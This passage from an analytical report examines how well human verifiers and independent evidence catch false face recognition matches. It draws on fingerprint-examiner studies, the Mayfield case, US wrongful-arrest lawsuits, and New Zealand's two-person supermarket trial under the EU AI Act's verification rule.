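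A force also needs to be careful when it applies the finding about similar partners to pairing verifiers. Averaging a good verifier's judgments with a poor partner's makes them less accurate. If both have to agree, a poor partner can only block matches and can't add false confirmations. A partner who tossed a coin for every alert would halve both true and false confirmations. The force would lose half of its true matches, and the share of confirmed alerts that are right would stay at 64%.

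Pairing people with different habits may be more useful. Super-recognisers and forensic examiners made different kinds of mistakes in the tests by Towler and colleagues, so one of each might share fewer mistakes than two people from the same group, though the pair would still miss any mistake they both made.

### What happens when fingerprint examiners work separately

Researchers have studied repeated checks of fingerprints for longer than repeated checks of faces, and the task is similar. A computer searches a database for the prints most similar to one from a crime scene, and an examiner then compares these candidates with the crime-scene print.

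Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2011), in *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions*, gave 169 examiners about 100 pairs of prints each. The pairs from different people were difficult ones, drawn from searches of a database of more than 58 million people. Examiners wrongly declared a match in 6 of 4,083 comparisons of these pairs, or about 0.1%. No two examiners wrongly matched the same pair.

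Each pair went to 23 examiners on average, so other examiners had roughly 130 chances to repeat one of the six errors. This is good evidence that a separate second check would have caught most of them, though six errors by five people are too few to show that it would catch every error.

The examiners also wrongly excluded many true pairs, and these mistakes did overlap. If the errors had been independent, two examiners would both have wrongly excluded a true pair in about 0.3% of cases. The researchers estimated the real figure at 0.85%, which gives an *r* of about 0.11 by the formula above. The errors overlapped because some prints were difficult. One was so distorted that 15 of the 18 examiners who saw it excluded the right finger.

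*Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (2025) tested whether a newer and larger database might produce closer lookalikes and more shared errors, using 156 examiners and candidates from the FBI's current system. Examiners wrongly identified 0.2% of the false pairs. One person made most of these errors, and again no other examiner repeated any of them. But other examiners repeated 15% of the wrong exclusions. If that is the chance that a second examiner makes the same mistake, *r* is again about 0.11.

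These results support separate checking, but a police force can't assume that its face verifiers would do as well as fingerprint examiners. Fingerprint examiners almost never accept a false pair, partly because they can answer "inconclusive" and work in a profession that treats a wrong identification as the worst error. Carragher and Hancock's volunteers couldn't answer "inconclusive", and they accepted about one false pair in five.

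### Four examiners and one wrong man

In March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed almost 200 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a plastic bag of detonators, and the FBI ran it through its database. The computer returned 20 candidates. An examiner, Terry Green, matched the print to the fourth, an Oregon lawyer named Brandon Mayfield. A retired examiner working on contract, John Massey, verified the identification, and the head of the unit, Michael Wieners, reviewed it and agreed. After Mayfield's arrest in May, a court-appointed expert, Kenneth Moses, also agreed.

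They were all wrong. Spanish police identified the print as that of an Algerian, Ouhnane Daoud, and Mayfield went free after 14 days in custody.

Massey and Wieners knew what their colleagues had concluded, and Moses knew that he was reviewing an identification. But *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (US Justice Department Office of the Inspector General, 2006) did not find enough evidence that the verification procedure had stopped Massey from disagreeing. Massey declined to be interviewed and left no notes on his reasoning. He did not depend on Green for assignments or promotion, and he had waited to see Mayfield's original inked prints before deciding. Wieners admitted that his respect for his two colleagues had biased him, but he was not acting as the formal verifier.

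They put more weight on the prints themselves. As many as ten features in the print from the bag fitted both Mayfield's finger and Daoud's, which is extremely unusual. Green then "found" further features in the blurred print because he had seen them in Mayfield's. He and his colleagues also explained away several differences that should have ruled Mayfield out.

Both explanations imply a high *r*. A close resemblance between prints can fool examiners who work independently, and knowing a colleague's answer makes a shared mistake even more likely. We can't tell from one case how much each contributed. We also can't be sure that a blind verifier would have caught the mistake in Mayfield's case, although Ulery and colleagues' results suggest that she would have had a good chance.

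The Inspector General found stronger signs of trouble in the laboratory's routine. Examiners said that colleagues hardly ever refused to verify an identification. Wieners had led the unit since 2001 and had never had to settle a dispute, although it had completed thousands of identifications in that time. In Ulery and colleagues' study, examiners working separately contradicted each other in 7.7% of cases where both reached firm conclusions about two prints from the same finger. The study used deliberately difficult prints, which would explain some difference, but not one between 7.7% and practically zero.

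On 13 April, weeks before the arrest, Spanish police reported a negative result for Mayfield, but the FBI stood by its identification. A rule that only requires a certain number of confirmations wouldn't have helped, since the FBI already had enough. By then its examiners had also learned that Mayfield was a Muslim and had represented a convicted terrorist. Wieners conceded that the examiners might have looked again more sceptically if the man had been a washing-machine repairman. What they had learned about Mayfield did not link him to the bag, yet it made his supposed fingerprint seem more convincing. Verifiers should therefore finish comparing the images before anyone tells them about the suspect.

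### Blind, non-blind and joint review

The AI Act requires separate checks but does not expressly require blind ones. How much does it matter if the second verifier knows the first one's answer?

Scurich and Albright (2026), in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, call non-blind verification (where the verifier knows the first examiner's answer) "worse than ineffective", because it makes an error look as if two people had independently reached the same conclusion. They give an example from a 2023 proficiency test on fired bullets, in which examiners wrongly matched about 19% of the more difficult non-matching comparisons. One examiner who made this mistake had a colleague verify his answer, and the colleague, who already knew what it was, agreed without discussion.

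They also describe the only study they know of on verification in firearms casework. The odds that the second examiner disagreed were five times higher when the check was blind, meaning that the second examiner didn't know the first conclusion. For example, if blind verifiers disagreed in 25% of cases, non-blind verifiers would disagree in about 6%. The effect was stronger when the first examiner had the higher professional status. Nobody knew the right answers in these cases, so the extra disagreements may include correct identifications that blind verifiers failed to confirm as well as errors they caught.

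A careful expert can evidently catch errors even when the check is not blind, so "worse than ineffective" seems too strong as a general verdict. *Miami-Dade Research Study for the Reliability of the ACE-V Process*, by Pacheco, Cerchiai and Stoiloff, tested 109 fingerprint examiners. When examiners saw two earlier conclusions before giving their own, they still declined to repeat a wrong identification 96.5% of the time, compared with 100% without that information. They also became less likely to repeat a correct identification (73.0% against 94.2%), which is hard to explain by simple copying. These results may not apply to a tired guard comparing two blurred pictures.

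Verifiers could also look at the pictures together. This probably fails the requirement of separate checks, but little would be lost by ruling it out. Carragher and Hancock cite research in which people matched faces better when they worked in pairs, but averaging the answers of two people who had not worked together brought similar gains. The benefit of a joint review seems to come mostly from having two opinions. Discussion adds the risk that the more senior or more confident person decides for both.

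If the second verifier receives only confirmed matches, the check isn't blind even when the first examiner's answer is hidden, because the verifier can infer it from the request. After the Mayfield case, the Inspector General recommended adding false pairs to a small percentage of all verifications, chosen by someone other than the first examiner. The FBI found suitable false pairs difficult and time-consuming to produce.

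According to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011), the FBI Laboratory blindly verifies cases in which an examiner has reached a conclusion on only one print, whether that conclusion is an identification, an exclusion or "inconclusive". A supervisor picks a verifier from a different team, who receives unmarked photographs instead of pictures of the search screen. Examiners told the investigators that they could not guess what the first examiner had concluded. Identifications of a single print, the riskiest kind, also get an ordinary verification.

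A deployer of face recognition could more simply send every alert to both verifiers at once. In the crowd example, the second verifier would check all 14 or 15 alerts instead of the 6 or so that the first had confirmed. She would still know that the system had reported a match, but not what her colleague thought of it. The eight or nine extra comparisons per crowd would add little work for a small control room. A force that gets thousands of alerts could do this for a random sample and for any match that might lead directly to an arrest.

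### When the verifiers disagree

Separate checks produce disagreements, and a bad procedure for resolving them can undo the benefit of the second check. Before its reforms, the FBI's laboratory let a supervisor pick another verifier if the first declined to confirm, and the supervisor did not have to record this.

The 2006 recommendations also warned against settling disagreements by discussion, because a verifier might be "talked into" agreeing, especially if the alternative was a formal finding that she was wrong. The Inspector General suggested that new examiners start over. The FBI instead kept a process in which the two examiners exchange notes and try to agree, and go to their superiors if they can't. But it now records every disagreement in the case file, and another examiner must do a blind verification of any identification that results.

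We can compare the options for face matches using the earlier example, in which three-quarters of false matches each fool 10% of people and the rest each fool 55%. Suppose also that three-quarters of true matches are each accepted by 95% of people and the rest by 55%, which gives the same 85% average as before. All verifiers work blind.

| Rule | True matches confirmed | False matches confirmed | Share of confirmed alerts that are right |
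|---|---|---|---|
| One verifier | 85% | 21% | 64% |
| Two verifiers; a disagreement counts as a no | 75% | 8% | 80% |
| Two verifiers; after a disagreement, two new people start again once | 85% | 12% | 76% |
| Two verifiers; after a disagreement, a third person decides | 89% | 16% | 71% |

In this example, starting again with a fresh pair after a disagreement confirms as many true matches as a single verifier but only a little over half as many false ones. About a quarter of the alerts would need a second pair. The new pair must not know that the first pair disagreed, and the procedure should stop after one repetition. If each further disagreement led to another new pair, the share of false matches confirmed would rise from 12% to about 16%, the same as when a third person decides.

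The best rule depends on what happens after a match is confirmed. If it could lead to an arrest, the safest choice is to reject any match on which the two verifiers disagree. In a search for a missing child, a police force may reasonably prefer to have a new pair review the match, or a third person if there is no time for a new pair.

With these error rates, the verifiers would disagree on roughly one alert in four. Trained staff who passed a demanding test should disagree less often. But if a pair has handled several hundred difficult alerts without disagreeing, a supervisor should check whether both are looking at the pictures.

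## What has happened where human checks were already required?

Several American police departments tell officers to treat a face match only as a lead, and a New Zealand supermarket group requires two trained employees to confirm every alert. Innocent people have still gone to jail or had to leave a shop. In the American cases, police allegedly ignored evidence other than the pictures or never looked for it. In the New Zealand supermarkets, staff misjudged the pictures or skipped the check.

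Most of the American accounts come from lawsuits that are pending or ended without a trial, so they often give only one side's version.

### Two candidates and one arrest

On 30 August 2024 a man tried to cash a fake cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky. Detective Ryan Kilmer ran a still from the security camera through face recognition software. The newsletter article *Federal Judge Rules Detective Can Be Sued for Jailing Man* (Uniting Now, 2026) reports that the software returned two people, Alain Vizcay Osorio, who lived in Nebraska and appeared in an old booking photo, and a man with a Facebook profile. Kilmer settled on Osorio, for reasons not given in the lawsuit.

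Osorio went to jail. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025 after he showed that he had not been at the bank, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). He is suing Kilmer for false arrest and malicious prosecution. He says in his complaint that under the Florence police's own policy, a match is only a lead and cannot establish a suspect's identity. He alleges that Kilmer failed to adequately investigate or verify the identification. Kilmer denies wrongdoing.

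On 6 November 2026 a federal judge, S. Chad Meredith, let the case go ahead. He ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also declined for now to grant Kilmer qualified immunity, which protects American officials from claims for damages unless they violated clearly established law.

When a defendant asks a court to dismiss a case this early, the judge generally has to assume that the facts in the complaint are true, so the judge has not found that Kilmer relied on the match alone. Crow's Nest's *A federal judge in Kentucky denied immunity…* (2026), a news digest, goes too far in stating as fact that the arrest was "based solely" on a match. The word "uncorroborated" fits the strong reading of the EU's ban, under which police need evidence from outside the pictures, but the reported passages don't settle whether a detective's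 own careful comparison would count as corroboration.

The arrest warrant was arguably the safeguard that failed here. Meredith saw "good reason" to believe that Kilmer would not have got the warrant if he had fully explained how he came to identify Osorio. A judge who reviews a warrant application is an independent human check, but the judge has to know that the software also suggested somebody else to take that into account.

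At most one of the two candidates could be the man in the bank, so the software had produced at least one false match. That was a warning, and a second verifier who saw both candidates might have refused to confirm either. Asking where Osorio was on 30 August would have been a better test, since his whereabouts that day eventually cleared him.

### Evidence that police allegedly left out

In late 2023 somebody tried to lure a child at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida. The local police asked the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office for help, and the office ran surveillance pictures through a face recognition system. Biometric Update's *Florida man's facial recognition match not probable cause for wrongful arrest* (2025) describes the result as a 93 percent match with Robert Dillon, who lived some 300 miles away in Fort Myers. Police arrested him at home in August 2024, and the authorities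 later cleared him.

Dillon sued in June 2026. ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), which the civil liberties organisation filed for him, accuses police of letting an error-prone system "stand in for an investigation". ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach* lists facts that police allegedly left out of the warrant application:

- The suspect was a "regular" at the restaurant, while Dillon lived five hours away.
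- Dillon had told police that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach.
- A search of a number-plate database had found no trace of his car near the restaurant.

If this is right, police looked for corroboration, found none and arrested him anyway. The number-plate search proves little by itself, because people can travel in someone else's car. But it's hard to see how a man could be a regular at a restaurant five hours from his home. Police also had nine months, so there was no emergency to excuse the omission.

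A careful look at the pictures might not have saved Dillon, because they were grainy. A good verifier should perhaps have answered "I can't tell", but a less cautious pair could easily have confirmed the match. The 93 percent similarity score may have made the match seem more convincing than it was, since such a score is not the probability that the match is correct.

The division of labour probably made matters worse. One agency ran the search, another investigated Dillon, and the judge depended on what the second agency wrote. Several people handled the identification without necessarily verifying it.

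Ban the Cams' *New federal lawsuit cites WESH 2 reporting on wrongful arrest* (2026), a campaign website's summary of television reporting, describes a second Florida man, Burgess, who faced fraud and theft charges after another false match. Under police policy, matches were investigative leads and did not amount to probable cause, the level of suspicion that American police need for an arrest. Officers allegedly relied on them anyway. McConvey (2026), in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, similarly argues that police in the Jacksonville arrests treated candidates as probable cause when they should have investigated them independently.

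A Tennessee woman spent six months in jail, the longest detention among these cases. Her complaint alleges that police in North Dakota used a match as probable cause without any corroborating evidence (McConvey, 2026, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*). Randal Reid, a man from Georgia, spent nearly a week in jail because of a false match in a Louisiana case. The sheriff's office there agreed to pay him $200,000 (Biometric Update, *Wrongful arrest in US linked to facial recognition error*).

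A week or six months in custody leaves plenty of time to check where somebody was on a particular day, but a rule that applies only at arrest doesn't require anyone to look again afterwards. The EU's ban, in Article 26(10), may still apply after arrest, because keeping somebody in custody is arguably a new decision with an adverse legal effect. Police would then need more than the match each time they decided to hold the person. But the ban may not apply if a judge makes the decision.

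### When the corroboration comes from the match

In 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking she had not committed, although they had more than a face recognition match. They had run video from a petrol station through face recognition and put a file photo of Woodruff in a photo lineup. The victim picked her, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Michigan Public's *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police* (2025) reports that Woodruff was eight months pregnant and spent ten hours in jail.

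Detroit's rules already called for a second examiner to review a match before detectives used it. If that review took place, it did not stop the error. The detective then obtained evidence from a witness, as a ban on acting on a match alone seems to require.

Software had picked Woodruff's photograph out of a large database because she looked like the woman in the video, so the witness was judging the same resemblance again. Anyone who remembered that woman's face would be drawn to Woodruff's picture, whether or not Woodruff was guilty.

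Suppose that 31% of candidates are the right person, as with the alerts in the earlier crowd example, and that a witness picks the real culprit from a lineup in 60% of cases. The table shows how much each kind of further evidence would then add. All the percentages are assumptions for illustration.

| Further evidence | Found if the candidate is guilty | Found if the candidate is innocent | Share of remaining candidates who are right |
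|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 31% |
| Lineup with a lookalike whom the software chose | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| Lineup with a suspect whom police found in another way | 60% | 10% | 73% |
| Location records | 80% | 2% | 95% |

The second and third rows describe the same procedure with the same witness. The third row assumes that the police's other source was as reliable as the software, so 31% of its suspects were also the right person. A lineup is much weaker evidence after a face search, because an innocent candidate is not a random member of the public.

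Police could have tested the match better by asking the victim whether the carjacker had been visibly pregnant, since Woodruff was eight months pregnant when they came to arrest her. Her lawyer, Ivan Land, said that police should have investigated further and relied less on face recognition.

A federal judge dismissed her lawsuit in 2025, and Land announced an appeal. Courts in such cases decide whether the police are legally liable, and officers can escape liability even for an arrest now known to be a mistake. The dismissal therefore doesn't mean that the identification was sound.

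By then Detroit had already changed its rules. In 2024 the city settled with Robert Williams, whom its police had wrongly accused of shoplifting after a false match. *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect* (White, 2024) reports that the city agreed to pay him $300,000 and change how police use the technology. Detroit police no longer arrest anyone solely because of a face recognition result, or because of a photo lineup that grew out of one. The lineup rule matters more for somebody in Woodruff's position, because a ban on arrests based solely on a face recognition result would not have protected her.

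### Corroboration and human review in state law

Police can easily ignore internal policies, since breaking one does not by itself make an arrest unconstitutional. Some states have therefore passed laws. Under Maryland's 2024 law, a face match cannot be the only basis for probable cause, and police must support it with evidence they obtained independently.

Washington's 2020 law requires government agencies to ensure meaningful human review of decisions that have legal effects. The reviewers must be trained and have the authority to change the decisions. The law also bars police from using a match as the sole basis for probable cause, but they may combine it with other lawfully obtained evidence.

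The difference in wording would matter in a case like Woodruff's. In Maryland, her lawyer could argue that the lineup was not independent evidence, since police included her only because of the match. That argument would be harder to make in Washington, where the lineup would only have to be lawful. Human review might not have helped her, because a trained examiner can study two pictures carefully and still wrongly conclude that they show the same woman.

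ID Tech reports that a New Jersey committee has advanced a bill that would limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants. Warrant applications are a sensible place to intervene, given what detectives in Kentucky and Florida allegedly failed to tell judges. A law could require every application to state that the suspect's name came from a face search, how many other candidates the software returned and which facts point away from the suspect.

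These rules don't help much if officers don't know how the technology works. In an Ohio murder case, both Cleveland police employees involved in a search with Clearview, a commercial face recognition service, testified that they had never been trained in it, according to Techdirt's *Ohio Judge*.

Police in Reno, Nevada, had no policy on face recognition when an officer named Jager arrested a man called Killinger, whom a casino's system had wrongly matched. Jager testified that police customarily accepted matches from reputable businesses as identification, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*. After a training session, he admitted that he would not make the same decision again. The EU's two-person rule would not fully solve this problem, because police who receive a name from a private company do not have to repeat the company's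 checks. The ban on acting solely on the system's output should still apply to them, at least on the strong reading.

### Twenty-five supermarkets with a two-person rule

The closest thing to a field test of the EU's two-person rule took place in New Zealand. From 8 February to 7 September 2024, Foodstuffs North Island ran live face recognition in 25 of its franchised supermarkets. Each store compared its customers' faces with its own watchlist of people who had behaved in seriously harmful ways. The Privacy Commissioner, Michael Webster, followed the trial and concluded in June 2025 that it had complied with the Privacy Act.

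The Privacy Commissioner relied on several safeguards, including a check of each alert by two trained employees who both had to agree, according to his office's *Supermarket trial of FRT inquiry results announced*. Under the current procedure in Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial Recognition Technology Privacy Impact Assessment Report* (2026), staff take no action unless two authorised people confirm the match as "reasonably identical". The procedure doesn't say that they have to examine the pictures separately, let alone blind. In this respect it is closer to the European Commission's 2021 proposal than to the final AI Act.

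The next table combines figures from the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Inquiry into Foodstuffs North Island trial use of facial recognition technology* and Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial recognition trial reduces harm by 16%, justifies use* (2024), the company's account of an independent evaluation by the analytics firm Scarlatti.

| Stage of the trial | Number |
|---|---|
| Face scans, including repeated scans of the same person | 225,972,004 |
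| Alerts | 1,742 |
| Matches that staff confirmed | 1,208 (69% of alerts) |
| Alerts after which staff approached someone | About half, or roughly 870 |
| People whom staff approached and then found to be the wrong person | 9 |
| Of these, people whom staff asked to leave | 2 |

Staff evidently didn't confirm every alert, since 534 went unconfirmed. If all 534 were false, then together with the nine known mistakes, the system raised one false alert per 416,000 scans. That rate is far lower than the 1 in 10,000 in the crowd example, although a shopper the cameras scanned many times had many chances to trigger an alert.

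On the same assumption, the two verifiers stopped 534 of 543 false alerts, or about 98%. The true rate is probably lower, since most people are bad at comparing unfamiliar faces and the verifiers were supermarket employees. Some of the 534 alerts may have been correct, and more than nine false alerts may well have got past the verifiers. Staff approached people after only about 870 alerts, so they must have left at least 300 or so confirmed matches untested. Someone they approached by mistake might also have left without protesting.

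By the previous section's estimate, two untrained verifiers whose mistakes overlap moderately would let through 8.7% of false alerts. If the supermarket staff did no better, and all 534 unconfirmed alerts were false, about 50 of the 1,208 confirmed matches were wrong. The published figures do not rule this out.

### Thirteen failures, or 117?

The company at first counted even fewer mistakes, reporting one misidentification and four cases in which staff established a customer's identity by speaking to them. The consumer organisation Consumer NZ points out in *Foodstuffs North Island's facial recognition trial* that those four were also mistakes, and that the true rate could be much higher.

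A critic of the trial, Sagen, in *Serious accuracy issues identified in Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*, draws attention to a passage in the inquiry's full report. The report estimates that the verification process failed up to 13 times. In these cases staff either approached somebody before two people had verified the match, or discovered afterwards that they had the wrong person. The notes on a further 104 alerts were incomplete:

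- In 70 cases they left unclear both whether the person was a match and whether staff approached them.
- In 31 cases staff had approached the person, but the notes did not say whether the match was right.
- In 3 cases the match and the approach were again unclear.

Sagen adds the 13 known problems and 104 unknowns up to 117 potential failures and later calls them all failures, which the notes don't support, because a missing note doesn't show that an identification was wrong. But the criticism of the record-keeping is fair. With so many unknowns, the process could have failed in anywhere from fewer than 1% of alerts to nearly 7%.

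Even the figure of 13 mixes two different problems. If staff skipped the second check, the stores need better supervision or a software lock. If two people looked and both got it wrong, the stores need better verifiers or better pictures. The evaluator attributed all nine misidentifications to a failure in the human process, which could mean either problem.

### Three forms of identification

The best-known mistake happened on 2 April 2024 in Rotorua. Te Ani Solomon, a Māori woman, was shopping for dinner with her teenage son on her 47th birthday when two employees told her she was banned from the store and had to leave. She told NZ Herald that she showed them three forms of identification but they kept questioning who she was. She saw a picture on their phone of a different woman, who was also wearing a cap.

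The company said that a duty manager and a colleague had approached Solomon, and called the incident "a genuine case of human error". It said its team "didn't err on the side of caution", but did not say whether both employees had compared the pictures before approaching her. Solomon later took her case to the Human Rights Review Tribunal, claiming the technology was discriminatory. RNZ's *Privacy commissioner inquiry finds supermarket facial recognition tech's use is justified* (2025) reports that the Commissioner could not be completely confident that the system treated Māori and Pacific people fairly, because its developers had not trained it on New Zealand's population.

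Whatever happened before the employees approached her, they had a second chance to discover the mistake when she showed her documents. A store may not know the name of a person on its watchlist, so a driving licence can't always settle whether the match is correct, but hers should still have prompted them to look at the picture again. A two-person rule doesn't by itself cover this situation, because two people have already agreed on the match. Verifiers are also likely to defend a conclusion they have just announced to a customer.

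A poor reference picture can lead to a wrong identification no matter how many people verify the match. Sagen cites the inquiry's finding that the company should have checked its watchlists for low-quality images before the trial began, and that its failure to do so contributed to one serious misidentification. Two employees now have to check each picture before they add it to a watchlist. Article 14(5) of the AI Act doesn't require this.

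Foodstuffs North Island raised its facial recognition threshold from 90% to 92.5% after false alerts harmed two people, according to MinterEllisonRuddWatts' *Privacy Commissioner releases findings on facial recognition technology trial* (2025), a law firm's summary. The company has since raised the threshold to 93%. It also changed its verification process and gave staff further training. Even if mistakes became rarer, it would be hard to tell which of these changes had helped.

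Future auditors also won't be able to use the company's records to check whether two verifiers were right, because the system deletes the customer's image at midnight. The system records the verifiers' names, and the company keeps other information about the alert for three years. Deleting the image protects customers' privacy, which was an important reason why the Commissioner approved the trial. Planted alerts with volunteers' photographs would avoid this conflict between privacy and auditing, because the stores could keep those pictures for as long as they liked.

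The evaluator still judged that the benefits outweighed the risks. It estimated that the system had prevented around 100 serious incidents, including assaults, a reduction of 16%. Nine mistaken approaches may be acceptable for that benefit, but the comparison depends on the count of nine being accurate.

### The right alert and the wrong customer

In early 2026, three staff members at a Sainsbury's supermarket in London made Warren Rajah leave because they wrongly believed that the store's face recognition system had flagged him. Even perfect verifiers would not have prevented this mistake. Donaldson (2026), in *Sainsbury's shopper wrongly kicked out of store*, reports that the company blamed "human error" and offered him a £75 voucher.

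On this account, the software had not matched Rajah to anyone. Even if two people had verified every alert correctly, staff on the shop floor could still have approached the wrong customer. Whoever acts on an alert should therefore carry the camera picture and compare it with the person in front of them. This comparison is easier than most because the picture is only minutes old and shows what the person is wearing.

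British police face the same problem with live cameras, and they are expanding their use. Merseyside Police will deploy live face recognition in Liverpool, and London's Metropolitan Police have started a pilot that gives 100 officers face recognition on their phones, Crow's Nest reports. An officer with a phone can at least ask the person next to her for a name, but a colleague who checks her match from a control room sees only what she photographed.

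When South Wales Police used live face recognition, officers reviewed alerts before acting. In 2020 the Court of Appeal of England and Wales held that this review did not relieve the force of its duty to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex.

### Which check would have made the difference?

The table gives a judgment on each of the main cases. These judgments assume the plaintiffs' allegations are true, though the defendants may still disprove them.

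| Person | Check that already existed | What went wrong | Would two separate verifiers have helped? | Would independent evidence have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osorio | Lead-only policy and a warrant | Alleged: no adequate investigation | Possibly, because the search returned two different men | Yes, he was not at the bank |
| Dillon | Lead-only policy and a warrant | Alleged: police withheld contrary facts from the judge | Uncertain with grainy pictures | Yes, police already had some |
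| Tennessee woman | The general need for probable cause | Alleged: no corroboration | Unknown | Probably |
| Woodruff | Review by a second examiner, then a lineup | The lineup repeated the resemblance | Not necessarily | Yes, if it did not depend on her looks |
| Solomon | Agreement of two trained employees | Admitted: human error | Only if they had followed the rule more carefully | Yes, if staff had taken her documents seriously |
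| Rajah | Staff were meant to act on the system's alerts | Admitted: staff approached the wrong man | No | Yes, a look at the picture from the camera |

Independent evidence does better than a second reviewer in nearly every row, partly because the cases that became known are the ones in which such evidence was most likely to work. Osorio could show that he was somewhere else, so prosecutors dropped the charges and he was able to sue. A man who was at home alone on the day of the crime may have pleaded guilty or may still be in prison, and no lawsuit will make his case known.

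Lawsuits make image checks look worse than they are, because when a verifier rejects a false match, nothing happens to anybody and no journalist writes about it. In the New Zealand trial, where 534 alerts were not confirmed, the check probably protected hundreds of people. Those alerts were counted only because a regulator was monitoring the trial.

These cases also can't be used to calculate how often police get it wrong. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) reports over a dozen wrongful arrests linked to face recognition in recent years. A dozen mistakes would be alarming if there had been 1,000 arrests, but would compare well with almost any other kind of evidence if there had been a million. Police rarely publish how many searches they run or how many arrests follow, and the dozen includes only mistakes that somebody discovered.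 A police force could learn much more by following up a random sample of its searches, including those that ended in a guilty plea, and checking whether any evidence besides the match pointed to the same person.
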